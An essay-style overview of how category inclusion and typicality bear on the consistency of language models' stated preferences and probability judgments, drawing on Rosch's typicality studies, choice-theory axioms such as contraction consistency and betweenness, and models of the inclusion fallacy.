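# Category inclusion and typicality in language models' preferences and judgments

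## Nested categories, typical members and stated preferences

Suppose someone asks a language model for its favourite animal, its favourite sea creature and its favourite mollusc (the group that includes snails, squid and octopuses). The three answers constrain one another. If the model names the octopus as its favourite animal, it should give the same answer to the other two questions, because an octopus is also a sea creature and a mollusc. If it names the dolphin, it should also name the dolphin as its favourite sea creature, but its favourite mollusc could be any mollusc, because a dolphin is not one.

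The constraint comes from category inclusion, the relation in which every member of one category is also a member of a wider one. Robins are birds and birds are animals, so robins are animals. Inclusion limits which answers are consistent with each other, but it doesn't determine which animals anyone ought to like. People violate limits of this kind in fairly regular ways, and much of this pattern is related to typicality, which is how good an example of a category people judge a member to be. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Typicality underlies the inclusion fallacy, for instance, in which people judge that a fact about robins is better evidence that the same is true of all birds than that it is true of ostriches. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the same habits.

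### Biological groups and everyday ones

Biologists group living things by descent. A clade consists of an ancestor and all its descendants, so for any two clades, either one contains the other or they share no members. For example, octopuses are cephalopods, cephalopods are molluscs, and molluscs are animals. Membership depends only on ancestry, so a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is.

Many everyday categories are not clades. A clade containing everything people call a fish would also contain frogs, birds and humans, because they all descend from the last common ancestor of those fish. A trout is more closely related to a human than to a shark. "Reptile" in ordinary use excludes birds, although crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards. "Sea creature" groups animals by habitat, so it includes dolphins, crabs and most molluscs, but not the garden snail.

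In the opening example, sea creatures and molluscs overlap, but neither category contains the other. A model could therefore name the octopus as its favourite sea creature and the garden snail as its favourite mollusc without contradicting itself, because the garden snail is not a sea creature. Naming the octopus and then the cuttlefish would be a contradiction, because both animals belong to both categories. Anyone who writes such questions has to check what each category includes before counting an answer as inconsistent.

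Everyday categories also have unclear boundaries. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, found that people disagree about borderline members, and that the same person sometimes judges them differently on a second occasion. Psychologists have left "animal" out of their materials because English speakers commonly use it to mean "mammal". In that sense of the word, a model could name "dolphin" as its favourite animal and "octopus" as its favourite sea creature without contradicting itself, because an octopus isn't a mammal. Clades with well-known names, such as birds, make better test material because their membership is less ambiguous.

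### Typical and atypical members

According to an old and influential view of categories, a thing belongs if it has the defining features, and every member is as good an example as any other. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch (1975) tested the second claim by asking 209 students to rate the members of ten categories, including birds, fruit, furniture and weapons. Each category had 50 to 60 members, rated from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor example, or not a member at all). She told the students not to rate members by how much they liked them, since a person may prefer to own a Pekinese without thinking that it best represents what people mean by a dog. Typicality and preference are therefore separate quantities, and any link between them has to be tested.

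The students agreed closely. When Rosch split them at random into two halves, the average ratings of one half correlated with those of the other at .97 or higher in every category. In nine of the ten categories, 95 per cent of the students gave the top-rated member a 1. *Categorisation and Idealised Cognitive Models* (Evans and Green, 2006) reprints part of the ranking for birds, which runs from robin, sparrow and bluejay down to ostrich, titmouse, emu and penguin, with the bat in last place. A bat is not a bird, so the bottom of the scale mixes poor members with non-members.

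Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, repeated the exercise in San Diego with 50 raters for each category. The dove, at 2.04, replaced the robin as the most typical bird. Robins and sparrows averaged 2.16, ducks 3.94, chickens 4.32 and vultures 4.74. Across the ten categories the two studies shared, the new ratings correlated with the old at .89 on average, but the correlation for birds was only .71, the lowest of the ten. The broad order of birds is dependable, but the exact order is less so, which matters when scoring a model against a single human list.

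People also respond faster when confirming that a typical member belongs to a category. *Coordinate Relations in Semantic Memory* (Gruenenfelder, 2020) describes the category verification task, in which people read sentences such as "Peas are vegetables" and confirm or reject them as quickly as they can. They nearly always know the answer, so researchers look at how long they take. People confirm that a sparrow is a bird sooner than that a hawk is. Rosch ran an early version in 1973 with six members from each of eight categories, and her typicality ratings predicted the response times. The gap in response time between typical and atypical members was far wider in ten-year-olds than in adults. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch took this as a sign that children learn the typical members first.

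Her 1975 experiments tested what a category name brings to mind. People saw a pair of words or pictures and decided whether the two were the same, and on some trials they heard the category name two seconds beforehand. How much the name helped with identical pairs depended on how typical the item was. In a parallel study with colours, hearing "red" sped up responses to good reds and slowed responses to poor ones, even when the name came only 200 milliseconds ahead. The word "bird" therefore seems to prepare people for something more like a robin than a penguin. If so, answers to questions about birds in general may be mostly about robins.

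When people list the members of a category, they name the typical ones first and most often. Human data give only limited support to the idea that these are simply the most common words, though the idea is more plausible for language models, which are trained on text. Uyeda and Mandler found an average correlation of .55 between typicality and how often people list a member, but only .20 between typicality and how often the word occurs in print. For birds, the second correlation was about zero. Their word counts were crude, since they could not separate orange the fruit from orange the colour. Invented categories provide better evidence because experimenters can equalise how often people meet each item. Rosch reports that people still listed typical members of these categories first.

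What makes a member typical? Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that typical members are those that share most attributes with the rest of the category. They gave 400 students the names of everyday things, 20 from each of six categories, and a minute and a half per name to write down its attributes. Every attribute then received a weight equal to the number of items in the category, from 1 to 20, that possessed it. An item's family resemblance score is the sum of those weights:

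score(*i*) = Σ *n*(*a*), taken over all attributes *a* of item *i*,

where *n*(*a*) is the number of items in the category that have attribute *a*. The rank order of these scores matched the rank order of typicality closely, with correlations from .84 for vegetables to .94 for weapons. Robins score well on such a measure because they are small, fly and sing, as many other birds do. Ostriches share the eggs, beak and feathers but little else.

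In the same study, the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common and the five least typical had two. For fruit, the counts were 16 and none. Yet people who heard about the results tended to insist that all members of a category must have a lot in common, even when they could not name an attribute without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that the category name makes people think of the most typical members, which do resemble one another, and that people then assume what is true of those members is true of the whole category.

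Typicality effects do not make category membership a matter of degree. Evans and Green discuss a 1983 experiment by Armstrong and colleagues in which people treated some odd numbers as better examples than others, though every odd number is fully odd. Typicality may explain why someone violates the constraints of inclusion, but the violation is still an error. Rosch argued that her findings describe judgments, which many different mental mechanisms could produce. Likewise, a model whose ratings of birds match those of students may reach them by a different process.

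### The level at which people name things

Typicality ranks members within one category. Rosch also studied nested categories, such as collie within dog, dog within mammal and mammal within animal. One level, called the basic level, has a special status in human thought. Rosch and colleagues (1976) attribute this to two opposing pressures: narrow categories are more informative, but drawing distinctions that serve no purpose is wasteful. They asked people to list attributes at three levels in nine taxonomies. People listed very few attributes for furniture, many for chair and not significantly more for kitchen chair. *Objects, parts and categories* (Tversky and Hemenway, 1984) describes the same jump in attributes from vehicle to car, with few more added for two-door car.

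The experimenters had expected oak and maple to be basic categories, in line with anthropologists' findings on how people name plants, but their American students treated tree, bird and fish as basic. People also identify pictures fastest at the basic level, saying "bird" sooner than "animal" or "robin" (Tanaka and Taylor, 1991). The basic level varies with people's knowledge. According to Evans and Green, Tzeltal speakers in southern Mexico usually name plants at the level of pine or willow, and one of the American participants was a former aircraft mechanic whose basic categories for aeroplanes were particular models.

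Favourites are hard to compare because answers can differ in how specific they are. A model might say "octopus" when asked for its favourite animal and "giant Pacific octopus" when asked for its favourite mollusc. The second answer is compatible with the first and only more specific, but a scoring program that just checks whether the two strings match would record an inconsistency.

### How to ask a language model what it prefers

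A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). At that stage it will complete "My favourite animal is" roughly as the writers of that text might have, with as many different favourites as they had. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it to imitate examples of good answers, then use reward to make the kinds of answer that people or other programs score highly more likely. The result is a fairly steady conversational character, whose stated preferences may come partly from the original text and partly from what the scorers liked. An assistant that says it has no favourites may well have learned that reply in post-training too.

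A stated preference is a pattern in a model's answers when it is asked what it prefers, as opposed to its behavior in a task. A model that picks octopuses over snails in nine runs out of ten has a stated preference for octopuses, whether or not it feels anything about either animal.

The simplest way to elicit a preference is to ask an open question many times, such as "What is your favourite bird?", and count the answers. The model can name anything, but the question closely resembles the listing task from the human experiments, so a bird may come up as a favourite partly because it comes up easily as an example of a bird. A forced choice between two options, such as robins and penguins, avoids this problem by naming both, but it requires many questions. Twenty animals make 190 pairs, or 380 questions if each pair appears in both orders, which is sensible because models sometimes favour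 whichever option comes first. Researchers can also ask for a rating, for example from 1 to 10. Ratings put a group and its members on one scale, so researchers can compare "birds" with "robins" directly, but it is hard to know whether a 7 for birds describes the average bird, the best one or the one that the word most readily brings to mind.

A model's answer can change from run to run, whichever form the question takes. At each step the model outputs a set of probabilities, and the software usually draws the next token at random in proportion to them. Users can often reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but rewording the question or reordering the options may still change the answer.

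Chance alone can make a model look inconsistent. Suppose a model answers "octopus" 60 per cent of the time and "cuttlefish" 40 per cent of the time, whether the question is about sea creatures or molluscs. If the questions come in separate conversations, the two answers will differ in 48 per cent of trials (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the model's tendencies are identical. One mismatched pair is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency, and a fair test compares how often each answer occurs over many runs. Asking both questions in one conversation can instead create false consistency, since the model may repeat "octopus" merely because the word is already in the text it is continuing.

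## What consistency across nested categories requires

A tester needs an exact definition of inconsistency to tell a real one from chance variation. The definition depends on what the model is asked to give. Category inclusion sets tight limits on probabilities and counts, and looser ones on choices and values.

### Probabilities and counts

Monotonicity is the rule that a set is never less probable or less numerous than a set it contains. If every member of *A* is also a member of *B*, then

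P(*A*) ≤ P(*B*) and |*A*| ≤ |*B*|,

where |*A*| is the number of members of *A*. Suppose a model gives a 30 per cent chance that the next animal to land on a window sill will be a bird, and a 35 per cent chance that it will be a robin. Every robin that lands is also a bird, so the second figure cannot be higher than the first. An estimate of 400 robins and 300 birds for the same park is wrong for the same reason. People break monotonicity in the conjunction fallacy, in which they judge a detailed description more probable than a broader one that includes it.

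Some pairs of figures look like violations only because they measure different things. A model might put birds at 20 per cent of the animals in the park and robins at 60 per cent of the birds. The 60 per cent is a share of birds, so robins make up only 12 per cent of the animals (0.6 × 0.2), less than the 20 per cent for birds. Likewise, a country can have far more individual robins than bird species.

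### Arguments from one category to another

Monotonicity also applies to inductive arguments. Take the premise that robins have a certain enzyme, and two possible conclusions: that all birds have it, and that ostriches have it. In any situation in which all birds have the enzyme, ostriches have it too. Therefore

P(all birds have it | robins have it) ≤ P(ostriches have it | robins have it),

where the vertical bar means "given that". A model that answers 70 per cent for all birds and 50 per cent for ostriches breaks this condition, and so do people when they commit the inclusion fallacy.

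If the conclusion is "birds have it" rather than "all birds have it", a reader may take it to allow exceptions. Ostriches could be among them, so rating this conclusion above the one about ostriches is not a contradiction.

"How strongly does the premise support the conclusion?" is also a risky question, because it could be taken to mean how much the premise raises the probability of the conclusion. Suppose that robins and ostriches are the only birds, and that each has a 50 per cent chance of having the enzyme, independently of the other. The chance that all birds have it is then 25 per cent. Learning that robins have it raises that chance to 50 per cent and leaves the chance for ostriches at 50 per cent. In this sense the premise supports the conclusion about all birds more strongly, even though that conclusion is still no more probable than the one about ostriches. A tester can avoid the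 problem by asking how probable each conclusion is if the premise is true.

### Choices

Contraction consistency is the rule that anyone who chooses an option from a wide set also chooses it from any narrower set that contains it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen called it property α. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, write C(*A*) for the options that someone chooses from a set *A*. In that notation, the rule for any option *x* in *B* is:

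if *B* ⊂ *A* and *x* ∈ C(*A*), then *x* ∈ C(*B*).

The crow family includes crows, jays and magpies. A model that picks the crow from all birds and then only the magpie from the crow family breaks the rule, because the crow was still available. But C(*A*) can contain several options. If the model ranks crows and magpies equally and above all other birds, both belong to C(birds), and it can name the crow one time and the magpie the next without breaking the rule.

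The rule does not work in the other direction. A model that picks the crow from the crow family is free to pick the robin from all birds. But if it does, choosing the crow over the robin in a direct comparison would be inconsistent, unless it likes the two equally. This inconsistency could easily arise if an open question about birds mostly brings up typical ones. Asking only for a favourite bird and a favourite member of the crow family would not reveal it, so the direct comparison is worth including.

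Regularity is the version for answers that vary from run to run. If *p*(*x*, *A*) is the probability of choosing *x* from *A*, then for any *x* in *B* and any *B* inside *A*,

*p*(*x*, *B*) ≥ *p*(*x*, *A*).

Regularity requires that removing options never makes a remaining one less likely to be picked. Suppose a model picks the robin in 50 per cent of runs, the crow in 40 and the magpie in 10. If it picks the crow in only 25 per cent of runs when the choice is limited to the crow family, it violates regularity. Picking the crow in 55 per cent and the magpie in 45 would satisfy regularity because both shares have risen, even though the crow was originally picked four times as often as the magpie.

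### Values

Betweenness is the rule that the value of an unspecified member of a category lies between the values of its worst and best members. Someone who values no bird above 8 cannot consistently value an unspecified bird at 9.

The rule comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, and he called it Averaging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, if two propositions *p* and *q* cannot both be true, then *q* is at least as desirable as *p* exactly when "*p* or *q*" is at least as desirable as *p* and no more desirable than *q*. For example, *p* could be "I get a robin" and *q* "I get a crow". If getting the crow is at least as desirable as getting the robin, then getting one or the other should be no worse than getting the robin and no better than getting the crow.

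A person can prefer mammals to birds and still like crows more than any mammal. Suppose they value cats at 6, dogs at 7 and crows at 8, but care much less for most other birds, so that a random bird is worth 5.6 to them. A random cat or dog is worth at least 6, so they prefer it to a random bird. In the lecture slides *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Endriss (2011) asks what a preference order over objects implies about an order over sets of those objects, and answers "in general, nothing". Under betweenness, someone who likes every mammal more than every bird must also prefer an unspecified mammal to an unspecified bird. But this person likes crows more than any mammal, so betweenness doesn't imply anything about which group they prefer.

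Betweenness is related to the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which covers pairs of gambles. In the table, *E* is any event, such as a coin landing heads, and *X*, *Y*, *Z* and *W* are outcomes.

| Gamble | If *E* happens | If *E* does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | *X* | *Z* |
| *g* | *Y* | *Z* |
| *f*′ | *X* | *W* |
| *g*′ | *Y* | *W* |

The principle is that anyone who finds *g* at least as good as *f* must also find *g*′ at least as good as *f*′. The gambles in each pair have the same outcome if *E* does not happen, so that outcome should not affect the comparison.

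Similar reasoning supports betweenness. Suppose someone likes crows more than robins and can choose between a guaranteed crow and a gamble that gives a crow on heads and a robin on tails. The two options differ only on tails, where the guaranteed crow is better, so the gamble is worth no more than a crow. The gamble is also worth no less than a robin, because it gives a robin on tails and something better on heads.

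Betweenness is a weaker condition than the sure-thing principle, as the Allais paradox shows. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from each, so these preferences conflict with the sure-thing principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they do not directly conflict with betweenness, which it calls Averaging. The sure-thing principle is also reasonable only if the choice of gamble does not affect the probability of *E*, an assumption that betweenness does not need. A model's violations of betweenness are therefore harder to justify than violations of the sure-thing principle.

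### What "a bird" is worth

Suppose that 60 per cent of birds are robins, 30 per cent are crows and 10 per cent are ostriches, and that someone values them at 5, 8 and 2. What is a bird worth to this person? Jeffrey's equation gives the value of a prospect as the average value of the ways it could turn out, weighted by how probable each would be:

value(a bird) = Σ value(kind) × P(kind | a bird).

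For a bird picked at random, this comes to 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6. But "a bird" could also mean a typical bird, which here is a robin, or a bird the person chooses, which would be a crow. The equation also covers these readings, with different weights. Suppose the alternative is a goldfish, which the person values at 5.3.

| Reading of "a bird" | Weights (robin, crow, ostrich) | Value | Bird or goldfish? |
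|---|---|---|---|
| Random bird | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 5.6 | Bird |
| Typical bird | 1, 0, 0 | 5 | Goldfish |
| Bird of one's choice | 0, 1, 0 | 8 | Bird |

Someone who chooses the goldfish over "a bird" may be consistent and simply thinking of a robin. But no set of weights that adds up to 1 can give "a bird" a value of 9, because an average never exceeds the largest number that goes into it.

Someone can consistently prefer mammals to birds but like crows best of all if the animal is drawn at random from the chosen category. If they can pick the animal themselves, they should choose birds over mammals, because they would pick a crow.

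### Why "birds" is ambiguous

The question "How much do you like birds?" doesn't specify how to weight different birds. "Birds" is a bare plural, a plural noun without a word such as "all", "some" or "the", and English speakers use bare plurals in several ways. "Birds fly" is a generic statement, a general truth that allows exceptions, and most people accept it despite ostriches and penguins. "Birds are animals" is true of all birds. Most listeners who hear "birds kept me awake this morning" will imagine typical birds, and probably not ostriches.

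A category name can also refer to all its members together. Someone might give more money to protect all birds than to protect crows, their favourite kind, because the larger project also saves robins and ostriches. Betweenness is about getting one unspecified bird, so this preference doesn't violate it. Economists who study preferences over sets also separate such cases. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, covers sets as uncertain outcomes, where the person will get one member without knowing which, and sets as opportunities, where the person gets to choose.

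A test therefore has to spell out the reading, for example: "Someone picks one individual bird at random from all the birds in this park and gives it to you." The word "individual" rules out picking one of the three kinds at random, which would give a value of (5 + 8 + 2) / 3 = 5, the same as for a typical bird. A tester who saw the answer 5 could not tell whether the model had averaged over kinds or given the value for a robin. Animals for which the readings give clearly different numbers make a better test.

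Specifying how to read the question also makes the test stricter. If the reading is left open, any answer from 2 to 8 satisfies betweenness. If the question is explicitly about a random individual bird, and the model has separately given the proportions and values above, its answer should be close to 5.6. An answer of 5 would still satisfy betweenness but contradict the model's own figures.

### Telling noise from violations

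Even when the question is clear, a model's answers can vary randomly between runs. Suppose a model names the crow in 40 of 100 runs when asked about all birds and in 34 of 100 when asked about the crow family. Regularity requires the second probability to be at least as high as the first. But the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is about 7 percentage points, so a drop of 6 points is weak evidence of a violation. A drop from 40 to 15 would be about four standard errors, which would very rarely happen by chance.

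Reversals are especially misleading when the two probabilities are close. If a model gives two conclusions the same probability on average, random variation will put them in the wrong order about half the time. The size of the reversals is more informative than their number, especially when compared with how much the model's answer varies when a tester repeats the same question.

The direction of the errors is also evidence, because purely random errors would not systematically favour robins over penguins. If reversals mostly occur when a typical member is involved, and are consistently in the same direction, typicality is a more likely explanation than chance.

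### Sen's objection

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. His argument applies even to contraction consistency, which looks like a minimal requirement of rational choice.

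Bossert and Suzumura (2008) quote an example from Amartya Sen in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. A dinner guest who can take the last apple from a basket or take nothing politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Her choices violate contraction consistency because she picks an apple from the larger set but not from a smaller set that still contains it. Her behaviour isn't irrational, since she wants both to have an apple and to be polite.

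In another example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option changes what the guest knows about the host. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) distinguishes the two examples. The rule about the last apple makes no sense without reference to what else is in the basket, whereas the wish to avoid drug users does not depend on the menu. The guest only learns from the menu whether the host is one.

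Answers about favourites could follow the same pattern. A person who dislikes giving the obvious answer might name the crow as their favourite bird because so many people say robin, but name the jay as their favourite member of the crow family because the crow is the obvious answer there. This violates contraction consistency if each option is just a bird. A language model could do the same if its post-training rewarded unusual answers.

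One reply is that the violation comes from describing the options badly. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, holds that a description should include every feature that matters to the choice. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are then different options, and the guest's choices no longer conflict. But redescribing the options can protect the rule by making it inapplicable. Baccelli and Mongin point out that once the options in Sen's examples have new descriptions, neither set contains the other, so contraction consistency no longer constrains the choices.

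Bossert and Suzumura start with the original options, remove those that a norm forbids, and apply the usual conditions to the rest. If politeness forbids taking the last apple, the guest's only remaining option is to take nothing. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango, though they would leave the last pear.

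Their own solution is to count an option as the same on two menus whenever the menus do not differ in any way that matters to the chooser. The rule still has some content, since many menus will count as equivalent. But an observer can apply it only by knowing what the chooser cares about, which was Sen's original point. They conclude that a failed test means the observer has described the options incorrectly, the chooser is inconsistent, or both. The test alone can't show which.

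This is a good reason to be careful with favourites. It also applies to values, since Sen (2012) lists the sure-thing principle among such conditions in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*. A tester can reduce the problem by stating the aim, for example by asking a model to choose the bird it likes most even if the answer is obvious, and then checking whether the violation persists. The objection is weaker against monotonicity, because a question about how probable something is already specifies the aim, and no rule of politeness makes a robin landing more likely than a bird landing.

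### Testing models against axioms

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes but does not run a systematic way to test language models against conditions of this kind. It relies on representation theorems, which show that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective, such as a set of probabilities or a ranking of options, could account for it. A tester can check the axioms using only the model's answers, without knowing the right ones. If the answers satisfy all the axioms, the theorem guarantees that no further test of the same answers could show that they violate that standard of rationality.

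The first of his three checks is whether the model's probabilities allow a Dutch book, a combination of bets that loses money for the model whatever happens. The model that gives a 30 per cent chance of a bird on the window sill and a 35 per cent chance of a robin fails this check. A bettor can buy a 30-cent ticket from it that pays a dollar if a bird lands, and sell it a 35-cent ticket that pays a dollar if a robin lands, which puts the bettor 5 cents ahead. If a robin lands, the two payouts cancel; if some other bird lands, the bettor gains another dollar; and if no bird lands, neither ticket pays. The bettor therefore makes at least 5 cents on two one-dollar tickets, or 2.5 cents per dollar of stakes.

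Andrews uses the largest such guaranteed profit as a score, which is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. In an earlier version of the paper, Andrews lists monotonicity among the constraints this check covers. The tester builds the events and so knows which ones contain which others, but this is less clear with everyday categories.

Andrews also suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, because answers given in different roles may not need to agree. He counts contradictions between paraphrases of the same problem as real violations. That makes sense if the paraphrases mean the same thing, but "birds" and "all birds" do not, so a tester first has to decide what "birds" means. Passing a consistency test doesn't show good judgment, since a model could be perfectly coherent with absurd probabilities and terrible goals.

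The second check looks for contradictions in a model's choices among bundles of goods at different prices. For example, its choices might imply that it likes one bundle at least as much as another, but it then buys the second when the first would have cost less. Chen and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on GPT-3.5, an early chat model, and found average scores above 0.997 out of 1. Andrews notes that they used only two goods and fairly few budgets, which leaves limited room for contradictions.

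A similar theorem covers choices from lists of items without prices, such as favourite animals. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite Marcel Richter's 1966 proof that choices fit a single ranking if and only if they satisfy the congruence axiom. Under this axiom, if a chain of choices shows that robins are at least as good as ostriches, no other choice may show that ostriches are strictly better. The axiom rules out some inconsistencies that contraction consistency allows. For example, a model that picks robins over crows, crows over ostriches and ostriches over robins has no consistent ranking, but contraction consistency does not apply because none of the three pairs contains another.

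The third check tests whether one set of probabilities and one set of values could explain a model's choices under uncertainty. Andrews knew of no study that had applied it to a language model. It would be the closest of the three to betweenness, but it works only for amounts of money, so it cannot show whether the value a model places on birds fits the values it places on robins, crows and ostriches.

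## Why people commit the inclusion fallacy

Suppose someone learns that robins have sesamoid bones, which are small bones embedded in tendons. Few people know which other animals have them, so someone asked whether ostriches do has to guess from what they know about the two birds. This is property induction, judging how far a fact about one category supports the same claim about another. Psychologists call an unfamiliar property "blank", and they use blank properties so that answers depend on the categories rather than on what people know about the property. Lance Rips introduced the method in 1975 and found that people extend a property more readily between similar categories.

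### Which arguments people find stronger

In *Category-based induction* (1990), Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues described 13 regularities in these judgments. They showed people pairs of arguments and asked which gave a better reason to believe its conclusion. In the table, the arrow runs from the categories that have the property to the category in the conclusion.

| Finding | Stronger argument | Weaker argument |
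|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Robins and bluejays → sparrows | Robins and bluejays → geese |
| Premise typicality | Robins → birds | Penguins → birds |
| Diversity | Hippos and hamsters → mammals | Hippos and rhinos → mammals |
| Conclusion specificity | Bluejays and falcons → birds | Bluejays and falcons → animals |
| Outside category | Flies → bees | Flies and orangutans → bees |
| Inclusion fallacy | Robins → birds | Robins → ostriches |

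Most of these judgments are sensible. Hippos and hamsters have little in common apart from being mammals, so a property they share is more likely to belong to mammals generally. *Human-like property induction is a challenge for large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2022) reproduces data in which about 90 per cent of people preferred the conclusion about sparrows to the one about geese. The preference for diverse evidence is less universal. A 1992 study found no sign of it in kindergarteners, although they did respond to similarity and typicality.

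The preference for birds over ostriches is different because it breaks monotonicity. Jönsson and Hampton (2006), in *The inverse conjunction fallacy*, make the problem easier to see by rewording "all birds" as "all ostriches, and all other birds", which makes it clear that the claim about birds is riskier.

People sometimes get such comparisons right. They rate the conclusion about birds above the one about animals, as inclusion requires, but break the same rule one level down. An explanation of the fallacy has to account for both results.

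### Similarity and coverage

Osherson and colleagues proposed the similarity-coverage model, in which the strength of an argument from a premise category *P* to a conclusion category *C* is a weighted sum:

strength(*P* → *C*) = *α* × sim(*P*, *C*) + (1 − *α*) × cov(*P*, *G*).

Here sim(*P*, *C*) is the similarity of the two categories on a scale from 0 to 1, *G* is the smallest category that contains them both, and *α* is a weight between 0 and 1. Coverage, cov(*P*, *G*), is the average similarity of *P* to the members of *G*. If there are several premises, the average uses each member's similarity to the premise category it most resembles.

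Suppose that robins have a similarity of 0.2 to ostriches and an average similarity of 0.6 to birds, and that *α* is one half. The smallest category containing robins and ostriches is birds, so

strength(robins → ostriches) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

When the conclusion is about birds, *G* is still birds. The model measures the similarity between robins and a whole category by averaging over its members, so both terms are now 0.6:

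strength(robins → birds) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

The model therefore produces the fallacy. Coverage is the same in both arguments, so the gap of 0.2 comes entirely from similarity. This gap equals *α* × (0.6 − 0.2), and it is positive for any bird that resembles robins less than the average bird does. Sparrows would not show the effect, because with a similarity of 0.9 to robins, the argument about sparrows would score 0.75, higher than the argument about birds.

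Unless robins are equally similar to every bird, some birds are less similar to robins than average, and the model predicts a fallacy for each of them. But under monotonicity, the claim about all birds can be no more probable than the claim about the least likely kind. On this account, people commit the fallacy because they judge the whole category by its average member instead of the member least likely to have the property.

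The same averaging produces the sensible judgments. Bluejays and falcons resemble the average bird more than the average animal, so the conclusion about birds scores higher than the one about animals. Someone can therefore get this comparison right without using the fact that birds are animals.

Diversity also works through coverage. In a simplified example, the only mammals are hippos, rhinos, hamsters and mice. The two large animals have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, as do the two small ones, while a large and a small animal have a similarity of 0.2. Each animal has a similarity of 1 to itself. Hippos and rhinos together then have a coverage of (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.6, whereas hippos and hamsters have a coverage of (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.9.

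Adding orangutans to the premises weakens the argument about bees because it widens *G* from insects to animals. Flies and orangutans together are less similar to the average animal than flies are to the average insect, so coverage falls even though there is more evidence.

### The fallacy with familiar properties

People commit the fallacy even without blank properties or a premise. Shafir, Smith and Osherson (1990), in *Typicality and reasoning fallacies*, asked 40 University of Michigan students directly for probabilities. The researchers first gave a short lesson on the phrase "every single". The students estimated the chance that every single car on the Massachusetts Turnpike at rush hour was American-made, and then the proportion of cars that were. Their average answers were .16 and .60, so they evidently understood the difference.

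The students then imagined interviewing a varied group of people in a shopping mall, including young lawyers, thin athletes and small-town bankers. They rated the probability of statements such as "Every single lawyer in the group is conservative" and "Every single young lawyer in the group is conservative". Each of the 15 pairs compared a whole occupation with part of it. All 40 students rated the statement about the whole occupation as more probable at least once, and did so in 10.1 pairs on average. In a second experiment, all but two of 47 MIT students made the error, in an average of 5.6 pairs.

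Chance alone could produce the MIT count, so the size of the errors is more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings of statements about whole occupations averaged .08 higher than those about subgroups in Michigan and .04 higher at MIT, when they should have been no higher. Three items, about unsuccessful athletes, thin athletes and young bankers, account for more than three-quarters of the MIT total. The MIT students put the chance that every athlete in the group was strong at .50, but the chance that every unsuccessful athlete was strong at .295.

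Differences in typicality predict where the large errors occur. The MIT students also rated, from 1 to 4, how typical each property was of each group. They rated strength 3.74 for athletes and 1.98 for unsuccessful athletes. Across the 15 pairs, the difference between the two ratings had a .87 correlation with the size of the fallacy, a result that random errors would be very unlikely to produce.

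Some of that correlation could come from students trying to be consistent, since the same students gave both sets of ratings in one session. But Shafir and colleagues found a correlation of .83 in an experiment on the conjunction fallacy, where one group of students rated typicality and another rated probability. For example, both groups read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. The probability group gave her an average probability of .40 of being a feminist bank teller and .24 of being a bank teller, and the typicality group rated her as more typical of feminist bank tellers than of bank tellers.

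People favour whichever option makes the better match. This is the narrower category in Linda's case and the wider one in the athletes' case, so people can't simply have a bias towards wide or narrow categories.

Shafir and colleagues suggest that people asked how likely lawyers are to be conservative may instead judge how likely a conservative is to be a lawyer. That probability is higher for lawyers than for young lawyers, because every young lawyer is a lawyer. However, it is also higher for lawyers than for Republican lawyers, and people seem unlikely to consider lawyers in general more typically conservative than Republican ones. Swapped probabilities might explain some of the errors, but comparing features seems a more promising explanation.

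### Shared features

The similarity-coverage model uses a hierarchy of categories to find the smallest category that contains those in the premise and the conclusion. Steven Sloman's rival model, from 1993, doesn't use a hierarchy. *Truthlikeness and the inclusion fallacy* (Cevolani, Coraci and De Benedetto, 2025) explains that Sloman's model treats every category, such as robins or birds, as a list of features. Learning that robins have sesamoid bones links this new property to the features of robins. The more of those features the category in the conclusion has, the more strongly it activates the new property, and the stronger the argument seems.

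In a simple version, the strength of an argument is the share of the conclusion category's features that robins also have. Suppose people think of birds as animals that have feathers and beaks, fly, and sing, and of ostriches as animals that have feathers, beaks and long legs, are very large, and run fast. Robins have all four of the bird features but only two of the five ostrich features, so the argument about birds scores 1 and the argument about ostriches scores 0.4. Robins match the bird list so well because it mostly describes typical birds. The calculation doesn't use the fact that ostriches are birds.

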